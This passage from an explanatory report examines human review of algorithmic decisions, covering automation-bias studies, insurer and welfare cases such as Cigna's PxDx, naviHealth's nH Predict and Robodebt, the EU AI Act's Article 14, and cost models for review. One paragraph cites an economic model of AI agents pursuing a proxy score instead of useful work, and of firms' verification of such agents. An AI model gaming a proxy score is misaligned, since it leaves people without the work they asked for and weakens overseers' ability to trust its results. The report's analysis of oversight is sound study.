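The argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith. A benefits office might buy unreliable software because its managers believe that caseworkers will correct the mistakes. Without caseworkers to rely on, the office might have tested the software more thoroughly or rejected it.

Green proposes shifting the burden from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with approval.

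One reply is that results vary too much between tasks to support a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. In the bird experiment, people working with the AI reached 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI alone. Reviewers may also improve accuracy on tasks where they have knowledge that the system lacks. For example, a caseworker can recognise back pay on a payslip without being better than the software at arithmetic.

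The design of a system also affects how well people catch its errors. Radiologists with similar training, reading similar cases, repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses more than twice as often when it gave a ranked list as when it gave a single diagnosis. Poor results in one experiment may therefore show only that its interface was bad. Article 14 also requires more than having a person present.

These replies weaken the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they do not resolve Green's concern about rules that assume people can. If error detection ranges from poor to good depending on the task and the screen, an agency needs evidence about its own. Article 14 leaves room to demand such evidence but does not clearly require tests with real overseers before use. The Joint Research Centre's experiment also shows that professionals may not correct a system's bias even when they are told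 about it.

The public review and testing that Green proposes take time, and could delay software that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it assists. In a more modest version, agencies would test oversight in proportion to the harm a wrong decision could do. This would keep Green's main point, that an agency should have evidence before it relies on human review as a safeguard.

### What laboratory studies cannot show about paid staff

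Most of these experiments lasted for a few dozen cases or fewer, so they cannot show how well a claims handler catches errors after confirming proposals every working day for a year. Participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. Most of the medical cases were simulated, so mistakes harmed no patients.

A quota gives case handlers less time to check a decision and a reason to skip the check. Participants in an experiment usually have no manager who counts closed files, no bonus for speed and no colleagues waiting for them to finish. A handler may see that a refusal is doubtful and confirm it anyway because investigating would take 20 minutes. In the data this looks like automation bias, but the handler may not trust the software at all. In that case, a lower quota might help much more than better explanations of the software's decisions.

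Other differences could make staff better at catching errors than the experiments suggest. They may know the software's usual mistakes and may care more about a real patient than an invented one, and they can ask a colleague or phone the doctor.

Evidence from real clinics is less alarming about whether physicians copy a system's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' consultations for some physicians. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, which suggests that they did not copy its assessments. But the trial did not plant errors, so it does not show how many the physicians would have caught.

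## What cost targets have done to human review in practice

Cost targets can weaken human review in three ways. Reviewers may get too little time to find a mistake, their employer may penalise them for disagreeing with the software, or the experienced staff who could have disagreed may have left. Journalists, courts and public inquiries have documented the first two far better than the third.

### Cigna's refusals in batches

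In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two US news organisations, described how the health insurer Cigna refused small medical claims. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system checks each bill against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts a given test or treatment, and marks the claim for refusal if the patient's illness is not listed. A doctor employed by Cigna then signs the refusal, because many US states require a doctor to review refusals on medical grounds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

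At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, about 40 hours' work at that speed. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 refusals in ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files, and at these speeds they could not have read them.

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. This was weaker than a formal quota, but a doctor who stopped to read files would have fallen behind colleagues in the PxDx column, which showed only speed.

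Most of the saving came from leaving out the review. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, said that checking every refusal by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then examined it. Cigna could not profitably spend $300 to refuse a $200 claim, so the cost of review protected patients with small bills until refusals cost almost nothing.

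In a 2014 presentation, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna acknowledged that this would "create a negative customer experience", but added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. One patient who appealed the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test waited seven months before an outside doctor found that the test had been medically necessary.

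Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews never deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes a court filing in which Cigna says the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when it is used. In its answer to one lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

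Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In that lawsuit, brought by patients in California, Cigna argued that its doctors did so by signing. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

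The court was deciding only whether the patients had a legal case, so it took their main allegations as true. It dismissed three of the six patients' complaints about PxDx, including those of the patient the case is named after, because Cigna showed that it had not used the system on their claims. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed by both sides in August 2026, lists two remaining plaintiffs and proposes 29 October 2026 as the deadline for their request to represent other patients. The earlier schedule had already set February 2027 as the date for completing that stage. No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law.

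### UnitedHealth's targets for agreeing with the software

A reviewer with plenty of time can still be unable to disagree. In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which the government funds for older and disabled people. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages care after a hospital stay for several of these plans. Its software, nH Predict, predicts when a patient will be ready to leave a nursing home by comparing them with a database of 6 million other patients. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces an investigation of the software by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT.

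STAT obtained documents showing a target for how closely patients' stays should match the prediction. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2024) describes a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted length, which naviHealth later narrowed to 1%. An article in the AI Incident Database dates the two targets to 2022 and 2023 and reports that case managers who missed them faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

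For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 3% is 12 hours and 1% is four hours. Few doctors could predict an old person's recovery from a broken shoulder that precisely. The Online Journalism Awards entry for the series describes the 1% as an overall target, which suggests it applied to an average over many patients. An average leaves some room for exceptions, but a case manager who disagreed with the software and let one patient stay five days longer would have to make up those days by shortening other patients' stays.

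According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that a patient needed more time. Herman told the podcast An Arm and a Leg that some employees felt they had to follow the algorithm and end the stays of people they knew could barely walk 20 feet. These staff believed they had spotted a mistake, so the reported problem was not automation bias, and a better interface or more training would have done little to help.

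UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions. That can be true even if a target exists, since a case manager can formally decide while following the prediction closely. Two of the most striking cases STAT reported show staff relying on a prediction, but they do not illustrate the target because they precede the documented 3% and 1% limits. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, a different insurer stopped paying for an 85-year-old woman's stay on day 17, after a prediction of 16.6 days. In 2020, a UnitedHealthcare patient's stay cost her family almost $40,000 before a judge ordered the insurer to pay.

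Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it broke its promise that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over records on projected savings, its internal AI Review Board, and the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of staff who recommend how long care should last (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). These records could show how strictly naviHealth applied the target. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code.

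The same order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the patients' account, but other changes in the same years could have contributed.

In May 2026, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) reset the timetable for evidence and for deciding whether the case can cover a whole class of patients. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that both stages were still ahead in mid-August. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

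Press reports often give nH Predict an "error rate" of 90%. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, traces this figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with the clearest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so a much smaller share of the other 9,980 refusals may have been mistaken, though that could still be thousands.

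Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a congressional committee chair, suggested a similar inference in a May 2023 letter to Cigna, which ProPublica reported. She cited a reversal rate of about 80% for refused requests for approval before treatment as a possible indication that PxDx was making patients pay for care their plan should cover. PxDx checks bills after treatment, so the rate may not apply to it.

In January 2026, the US government began a trial called WISeR in six states, in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. The companies receive a share of the spending they avert. A licensed clinician must confirm each refusal, but the companies have a financial incentive for clinicians to approve the refusals. The trial's results will help test whether quality rules can offset that incentive.

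### Poland's job centres

When Poland used software to profile unemployed people, some managers discouraged clerks from changing the results. Campaigners at the Panoptykon Foundation and AlgorithmWatch reported that clerks changed only 0.58% of them. The campaigners attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

A short questionnaire that sorted people into three groups probably got more than one case in 170 wrong. But nobody measured its error rate, and an override rate alone does not prove that clerks missed mistakes.

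The profiling was meant to direct limited staff time and money towards the people most likely to benefit. Those in the third group, whom the software rated hardest to place, could get very little help. Changing someone's profile could therefore require the office to give them more of an adviser's time. Poland abolished the system after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018, for reasons unrelated to how rarely clerks changed profiles, that the government had set out the data it collected in the wrong kind of legal instrument.

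### Robodebt and the missing reviewer

Australia's Robodebt scheme largely removed human review. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, according to the catalogue record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The 2015 budget forecast savings of about A$1.7 billion over five years from the wider package of welfare checks.

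The scheme relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 between July and December and receive benefits from January to June. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. The system would then treat the benefits as an overpayment, even though the student had reported everything correctly.

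Under the older process, an official investigated such a discrepancy and could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the student had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. This moved the work of review from paid staff to benefit recipients, so most of its cost no longer appeared in the department's budget. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the automation as "extremely rigid", with business rules that could not depart from defined actions.

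In early 2015, another department, Social Services, warned that the plan might need a change in the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The proposal that later went to Cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use income averaging to determine entitlement, and the Commission found the proposal misleading. Tribunals also rejected debts based on averaging, but the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Tribunal members had the time, expertise and power to overturn the debts in front of them, but they could not stop the government from issuing more.

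The Commission blamed the pursuit of savings more openly than most inquiries do. Its preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), criticises how far public servants went to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings", and describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

Robodebt wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each (The New Daily, 2023). In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, and a later government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. Together these sums roughly equal the savings forecast in 2015, although most of the first settlement consisted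 of refunds and cancelled debts.

Scott Morrison, the minister who had put the measure forward, rejected the Commission's criticism of his role. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese released the report in July 2023, his statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the report's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

### Dutch officials who did not know why a file was flagged

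From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to score childcare-benefits applications. An official manually reviewed those with the highest scores, but the authority withheld the information that would have made this review useful. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the official was not told why the model had given a high score.

The model's score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who had seen this could have objected to it, or at least discounted the score. But the official was not told why the model had flagged the file, and so could not judge whether the suspicion was justified. Extra time might have helped the official examine the applicant's invoices, but it would not have revealed the discrimination.

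Amnesty describes pressure on the tax authority to show that its fraud controls recovered enough money to justify their cost. Officials could recover money easily because they applied the law so strictly that a small error, such as a missing signature, could force parents to repay a whole year's benefit. Officials used the model's scores to help choose whom to examine, but the model was only one cause of the scandal because the harsh rules determined how much those families lost.

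Tens of thousands of parents were affected. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the Dutch government resigned a month later. In December 2021, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. The state has apologised and is compensating the parents.

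### Helpdesks that cut too many people

Helpdesk agents usually review a chatbot's answer only after a customer contacts them about a mistake. Cutting agents therefore removes a way for customers to appeal to a person.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer-service chats. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction and would improve profit by $40 million that year. Customers resolved their requests in under two minutes, down from 11.

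The 11 minutes cannot have been staff time, because 700 agents each working 160 hours a month would have just under three minutes for each of 2.3 million chats. Klarna's agents presumably handled several chats at once, so the assistant saved customers more time per chat than it saved staff. A company that based its business case on nine minutes of wages per chat would have overestimated the saving about threefold.

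In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. It seems to have decided that it had cut the human part of the service too far, but it continued to automate the rest. In November 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

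In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised, said its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant factors, and let the staff keep their jobs.

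The bank's own figure of 2,000 saved calls a week did not fit well with cutting 45 jobs. If each call took ten minutes, the bank would save 333 hours a week, or the time of about nine full-time employees. The calls would have had to last around 50 minutes each to account for all 45 jobs. Some of the 45 employees may have done other work too, but making this comparison before the announcement would have given the bank a useful warning.

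Other companies may be rehiring experienced staff less visibly. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, describes former senior staff who return as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them. The article also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of employees replaced by AI will be rehired by 2029. The article is an opinion piece and the Gartner figure is a prediction, so neither measures how much oversight companies have lost.

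People brought in to check AI may not do the checking themselves. McClune recounts a September 2026 report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune blames the volume of work, but low pay or boredom could have had the same effect. Whatever the cause, software was doing reviews that people appeared to be doing.

None of these cases directly shows that mistakes went uncorrected because experienced staff had left. Klarna admitted that quality had fallen but did not publish an error rate, and Commonwealth Bank changed course before most of the damage could occur. The mechanism is plausible, because a new agent is less likely to know that a confident answer is wrong, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

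### Automation without known harm

In July 2025, Allianz's Australian business launched Project Nemo, an automated system for claims of up to A$500 for food that spoils in a power cut. Mistakes in these claims cost little and are easy to correct. Seven AI agents check details such as the policy's cover, the local weather and signs of fraud, and an employee makes the final decision on payment. Allianz says the system cut processing and settlement time by 80%, from several days to less than one.

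These claims differ from the ones Cigna refused in several ways. The software can check the main fact against weather records, which do not depend on a doctor's judgement. The amounts are small, and a claimant whose frozen food has spoiled benefits from quick payment. An employee also sees the result before it takes effect. If Allianz set a steep enough target, that employee's review could become as nominal as that of Cigna's doctors, but a mistake would then deprive someone of a few hundred dollars for groceries rather than of rehabilitation.

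The US insurer Lemonade treats payments and refusals differently. In 2016 it paid a claim for a stolen coat in three seconds, and in 2021 it said that it never lets AI reject a claim. A mistaken payment costs Lemonade money, so it has a reason to find and fix the fault, but the customer bears the cost of a wrong refusal. Cigna says that it built PxDx to speed up payments. If it had used the system only for approvals, the 1.2-second reviews would have harmed few patients.

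Reuters reported in November 2025, citing a source, that Allianz Partners, the group's travel-insurance and assistance business, might cut up to 1,800 call-centre jobs over the following 12 to 18 months because of AI. These staff deal with problems such as medical emergencies abroad, which may be much harder for a chatbot to handle than a claim for spoiled food, so the success of Project Nemo is weak evidence of what would happen at Allianz Partners.

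### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each of the three mechanisms takes different evidence to detect. Lack of time is visible in the logs, as it was at Cigna. An auditor couldn't find penalties for disagreeing that way, because a case manager at naviHealth could have spent an hour on a file and still entered the predicted date. Finding those penalties would require looking at performance reviews and dismissals, which is why the Minnesota order matters. Loss of experience may show up only when an organisation compares its reviewers' results before and after the cuts, and no organisation described here has published such a comparison.

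Time limits and quotas can together penalise careful work. If handlers at an insurer have 32 seconds per file, those who take longer to read the letters will miss their quota, and some of the most careful may then resign.

The table shows the main weakness in each case and whether Article 14 would have applied if the same thing had happened in the EU with a new system after 2 December 2027.

| Case | Main weakness in the review | Would Article 14 have applied? |
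|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Too little time | No, if the insurer is private |
| UnitedHealth's naviHealth | Penalties for disagreeing, as alleged | Probably, if the insurer acts for a public authority |
| Poland's job centres | Too little time and pressure not to disagree | Only if the scoring counts as AI |
| Robodebt | No reviewer before the debt notice | Probably not, because the rule was fixed |
| Dutch childcare benefits | No reason given for the flag | Yes |
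| Klarna and Commonwealth Bank | Fewer staff to correct the bot | No |
| Allianz's food claims | None known | No |

The Dutch case is the clearest because the model helped a public authority check eligibility for benefits and would have met the definition of AI, since it learned from past cases. Officials could not interpret the model's score, which Article 14 would have required the provider to enable them to do.

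How the AI Act would apply to a case like UnitedHealth's depends on who provides the insurance. Medicare Advantage is a public benefit run by private companies, so the insurer in a similar European scheme would probably be acting for a public authority. UnitedHealth's argument that nH Predict is only a guide probably wouldn't help, because a prediction based on a patient's health is a form of profiling.

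Robodebt did the most documented financial harm of these cases, but the AI Act might not have covered it, because dividing a year's income by 26 doesn't involve the inference that the Act's definition of an AI system requires. The Act may not have covered the Polish system for a similar reason, if officials had fixed the points for each answer. It might also not cover PxDx, even if a public health fund used it, because PxDx matched bills against a list. The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions could still have applied to a Robodebt notice that no official had reviewed.

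If a public authority put the Dutch model into service in 2026 and never significantly changed its design, the model would not have to comply with Article 14 until August 2030. The actual model had been running for about six years by the time the scandal became national news.

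## What human review costs and how to spend it well

A target for review time saves money but lets some mistakes through, and an organisation can weigh the savings against the mistakes before it sets the target. Suppose a health insurer receives 10,000 claims a month. Its software flags 2,000 of them for refusal, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer costs €40 an hour. A real insurer would have to measure its own figures.

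### A ten-minute check and a two-minute check

At ten minutes per claim, reviewing all 10,000 claims costs about €66,700 a month, and reviewing only the proposed refusals costs about €13,300. If reviewers catch 60% of the wrong refusals, 40 remain.

A manager then sets a target of two minutes per review. The monthly cost of reviewing refusals falls to about €2,700, but reviewers no longer have time to read a whole doctor's letter, and they catch only 15% of the wrong refusals, leaving 85 uncorrected. That is 45 more than before the target, and the insurer saves about €10,700 a month in review costs, or about €237 for each additional wrong refusal.

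If the average bill is €400, the 45 patients lose €18,000 between them, which the insurer keeps on top of the €10,700 saving. Some of the patients may also stop treatment they cannot afford. The manager's monthly report includes only the lower cost of review.

The result depends heavily on how many errors reviewers can catch in two minutes.

| Wrong refusals caught in two minutes | Extra wrong refusals compared with ten minutes | Review cost saved for each |
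|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | €178 |
| 15% | 45 | €237 |
| 30% | 30 | €356 |
| 45% | 15 | €711 |
| 55% | 5 | €2,133 |

Each amount in the last column is a break-even point, so the target makes sense only if a wrong refusal does less harm than that amount. If most mistakes were as easy to spot as a wrong date, a short check might be enough. The detection rate at ten minutes matters just as much. If reviewers caught only 20% of errors in ten minutes, the extra time would find only five more errors than the two-minute check, and the insurer should probably improve the screen before it pays for more time.

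An insurer can review refusals carefully and still keep most of the saving from automation. If handlers need 12 minutes to decide a claim unaided, 10,000 claims cost €80,000. With software at €0.40 a claim and ten minutes of review for each proposed refusal, the insurer pays about €17,300, or 78% less. With the two-minute check, it pays about €6,700, or 92% less. The insurer can therefore afford the ten-minute check if its savings target is 75%, but not if it is 90%.

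### The general formula

Reviewers also overturn some refusals that were correct. A full comparison has to include those mistakes:

Total cost = (*n* × *t* × *w*) + (*m* × *H*) + (*f* × *K*)

The cost of review is the number of outputs reviewed (*n*) times the hours spent on each (*t*) times the hourly cost of a reviewer (*w*). The formula then adds the harm from reviewers' mistakes, which is the number of missed errors (*m*) times the harm each one does (*H*), plus the number of correct outputs wrongly overturned (*f*) times the harm each reversal does (*K*).

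Suppose a wrong refusal does €800 of harm, €400 for the bill and €400 for delayed treatment and the patient's time. Overturning a correct refusal costs €400, which other policyholders eventually pay through their premiums. Reviewers overturn 2% of the 1,900 correct refusals when they have ten minutes, and 1% when they have two, because they then question fewer proposals.

| Review of refusals | Cost of review | Harm from missed errors | Harm from overturned correct refusals | Total |
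|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €80,000 | €0 | €80,000 |
| Two minutes | €2,700 | €68,000 | €7,600 | €78,300 |
| Ten minutes | €13,300 | €32,000 | €15,200 | €60,500 |

The two-minute check is barely better than no review. If hurried reviewers overturned 2% of correct refusals instead of 1%, it would be worse than none, at about €85,900. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises a consultation in which some respondents warned that human intervention could make a system's output less accurate, as it would in that case.

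*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of workers who hand tasks to AI, includes a cost that managers may forget, that of redoing a task when a check reveals an error. If reviewers catch 60 wrong refusals and need 12 minutes to decide each one again, this adds €480 a month. The model also allows for each further improvement in detection to cost more than the last. Early checks find the obvious mistakes, while deeper ones may require recalculating the result, consulting outside sources or asking an expert. The insurer's reviewers catch 15 errors in the first two minutes, at about €178 each, and another 45 in the next eight, at about €237 each.

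The harm of a missed error is the hardest figure to set. For a physiotherapy bill, €800 may be reasonable, but a wrong refusal of housing support could cause someone to lose their home. The total also doesn't show whether the missed errors mostly affect one group, such as patients with rare illnesses.

### Why an insurer may buy too little review

An organisation that bears little of the harm has a reason to review less than the formula supports. Leaving aside correct refusals, each additional error that the ten-minute check catches costs the insurer €237 in review time and obliges it to pay a €400 bill. If reviewers miss the error, the insurer usually pays nothing. If one patient in ten objects, and the insurer then pays the bill and spends €150 handling the objection, each missed error would cost it €55 on average. The insurer would therefore be €582 better off for each error its reviewers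 miss, or about €26,200 a month.

On these figures, the insurer would lose money by catching errors even if its reviewers worked for free. The longer check would pay for itself only if missed errors cost the insurer an average of at least €582 each in fines, damages and lost customers. If only one missed error in ten is discovered, each discovered error would have to cost more than €5,800 on average. Many insurers will want to pay what they owe anyway, but a manager with a savings target will find little in the monthly figures to support that choice.

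*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about firms that deploy AI agents. Each firm decides how much to spend on verification by weighing the cost against the liability it actually faces. As that liability approaches zero, spending on verification falls towards the minimum feasible level. Insurance requirements, legal enforcement, disclosure rules and reputational risk all increase that spending. A firm with more agents also has more reason to check them, if it pays for some of their failures.

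Another economic model, in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), finds that owners do not necessarily buy too little of the verification that makes AI agents do useful work instead of pursuing a proxy score. When all firms verify more, production expands and wages rise, which lowers each owner's return below what they expected. If the firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification can make society better off. But society also gains if firms start from the amounts they would choose for themselves and move some spending from AI capacity to verification. The argument for less verification depends on wages across a whole sector, so it is a weak defence for an insurer whose patients bear the consequences of its mistakes.

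Public bodies have a similar problem. When a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, its own spending falls, but another department may have to pay for shelter if the applicant becomes homeless.

### Approving automatically and reviewing refusals

The cheapest large improvement is to let the software approve claims and have people decide the ones it would refuse. In the example, this cuts the cost of review by 80%, and reviewers still catch the same 60 wrong refusals.

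Reviewing the 8,000 approvals would cost another €53,300 a month. At €400 a payment, reviewers would have to stop 133 wrong payments to cover this. If they catch 60% of errors, about 222 of the approvals, or 2.8%, would have to be wrong. Below that rate, checking every approval costs more than it recovers, and reviewers would also turn down some valid claims.

The main weakness is fraud. Customers who learn that nobody reads small approved claims may start to inflate them, so a 1% error rate this year may not hold next year. Randomly checking 200 approvals a month, at ten minutes each, would cost about €1,300 and give some warning. Lemonade's rule that only people may reject a claim shows that at least one insurer considers the arrangement workable, but one company's experience is weak evidence about fraud elsewhere. The arrangement would also work badly for an agency that finds it hard to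 recover money, because a wrong benefit payment may leave the recipient with a debt.

### Sending reviewers the right cases

An insurer that cannot afford a ten-minute review of every refusal can review only some of them. Suppose 100 of its 2,000 monthly refusals are errors, and it has €2,700 a month for review, enough to spend two minutes on every refusal or ten minutes on 400. Two-minute reviews catch 15 errors. If the 400 refusals with the lowest confidence scores from the software contain 60 of the errors, ten-minute reviews of those refusals catch 36. If the scores are unrelated to errors, the 400 contain only about 20, and reviewers catch 12. Ten-minute reviews are the better use of the money when the 400 refusals contain more than 25 errors.

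Referral still misses errors the system makes with high confidence. If 80 of the 100 errors are of this kind, reviewers never see those 80, however carefully they check the cases referred to them.

Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to which cases a person should review. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a person equals the expected gain from changing the decision after hearing from them. A review that could not change the decision therefore has no value for that decision, even if the reviewer knows far more than the software.

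The best cases to check therefore depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is valid. Refusing the claim causes expected harm of €800 × *p*, and paying it causes expected harm of €400 × (1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is one third, so the software should propose paying any claim with a higher *p*. A reliable reviewer is most useful for claims with *p* near one third, where either decision has a high expected cost. Software that ranks claims by its own uncertainty would instead put claims with *p* near one half first.

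Shah and colleagues tested this with 500 chest X-rays, an image classifier and five radiologists. Each radiologist had looked for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of reader and condition. The researchers compared several methods for choosing which images a radiologist should review. The table shows each method's average gain over the classifier alone, in points per image, when radiologists reviewed a fifth of the images.

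| How the method ranked images | Finding disease and ruling it out count equally | Finding disease counts five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from changing the decision | 0.164 | 0.191 |
| Distance from the decision threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| The classifier's uncertainty | 0.144 | 0.149 |
| At random | 0.076 | 0.109 |

All three ways of ranking did much better than chance. When one kind of mistake counted more than the other, ranking by uncertainty lost much of its advantage, while ranking by distance from the threshold did almost as well as the full method. This is useful for a claims department, which can calculate the distance without predicting what each reviewer will find. When ruling out disease counted five times as much as finding it, no method gained more than 0.003 points at any budget, because the radiologists' answers hardly ever changed the decision.

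A workplace would probably gain less. The radiologists' readings came from an earlier study, so the classifier could not sway them, and a statistical model combined the readings with the classifier's output. Shah and colleagues also warn that badly chosen weights can take human review away from whole groups of people, and they recommend checking which groups lose it. For example, an insurer that measured harm only by the size of the bill would rarely review a refused €40 prescription, even though a patient on a low income might go without the medicine.

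The software may also be more reliable for some types of claim than others, and which ones may not be known at the start. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm that uses the results of human checks to direct later checks to where they are most needed. An insurer could begin by checking dental, hospital and physiotherapy refusals equally, then move reviewers towards the type with the most errors. The paper reports tests on synthetic data and a survey, so the algorithm's performance on insurance claims is unknown. Like any method that learns from past checks, it needs some continuing checks of claims that look safe, or changes in them will go undetected.

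### Measuring errors and reviewers

The insurer needs to know what share of refusals are wrong before it can decide how much review to pay for. With the harms assumed above, a ten-minute check of every refusal is worthwhile only if more than about 3% of refusals are wrong. Below that rate, the cost of review and of overturning correct refusals exceeds the harm prevented.

A random sample can estimate the error rate. Suppose experienced handlers decide 200 of the 2,000 refusals afresh each month, spending 20 minutes on each, at a cost of about €2,700. If they find ten errors, the estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%, so the insurer can't yet tell whether it is above 3%. If four months each give the same result, the range narrows to about 3.6% to 6.7%, and the insurer can be fairly confident that the rate is above 3% and the ten-minute check is worth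 its cost.

The accuracy of the sample's estimated error rate depends on how many errors its checkers catch. If they catch 60%, as the ordinary reviewers do, they will estimate the rate at 3% when it is really 5%, and the insurer may conclude that review is hardly worth having.

The result also depends on what share of mistakes reviewers catch, which the insurer can measure by planting errors in files. It could give reviewers 40 such files under the two-minute limit and another 40 with ten minutes each. If they caught six errors in the first set and 24 in the second, the difference would be too large to put down to chance. Reviewing all 80 files would take eight hours and cost €320 in reviewers' time, compared with the €10,700 a month the department may be about to save by cutting review time.

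A realistic test costs more because it has to include correct files, since reviewers look harder when they know every file contains an error. If one file in ten is wrong, the test needs 800 files and costs €3,200. Mixing planted files into ordinary work would avoid most of this cost, since reviewers have to read the real files anyway. But an organisation that follows AESIA's advice to plant errors only in test environments has to pay for the larger test. In its insulin pump example, AESIA also recommends particular attention to staff training and evaluation when a new version changes the data or the model. A reviewer who has learned to look for missing second pages may be slow to notice a different model's mistakes.

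The detection rate in a test with planted errors is still more likely to be too high than too low. A manager who invents the errors may choose ones that are easier to find than real ones, and even one error in ten is twice the rate in the insurer's real refusals.

### Protecting time and the freedom to disagree

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit on review as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs that need review, *L* is the time a proper review takes, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. The insurer needs 333 hours a month to review its 2,000 refusals at ten minutes each. If a software update raises the number of refusals to 3,000 and the staff stays the same, the time available for each falls to six minutes and 40 seconds, even though no one decided to cut it.

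The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Patent examiners decide applications themselves instead of checking a machine's proposals, but the result supports the assumption that people are more likely to approve things when they have less time.

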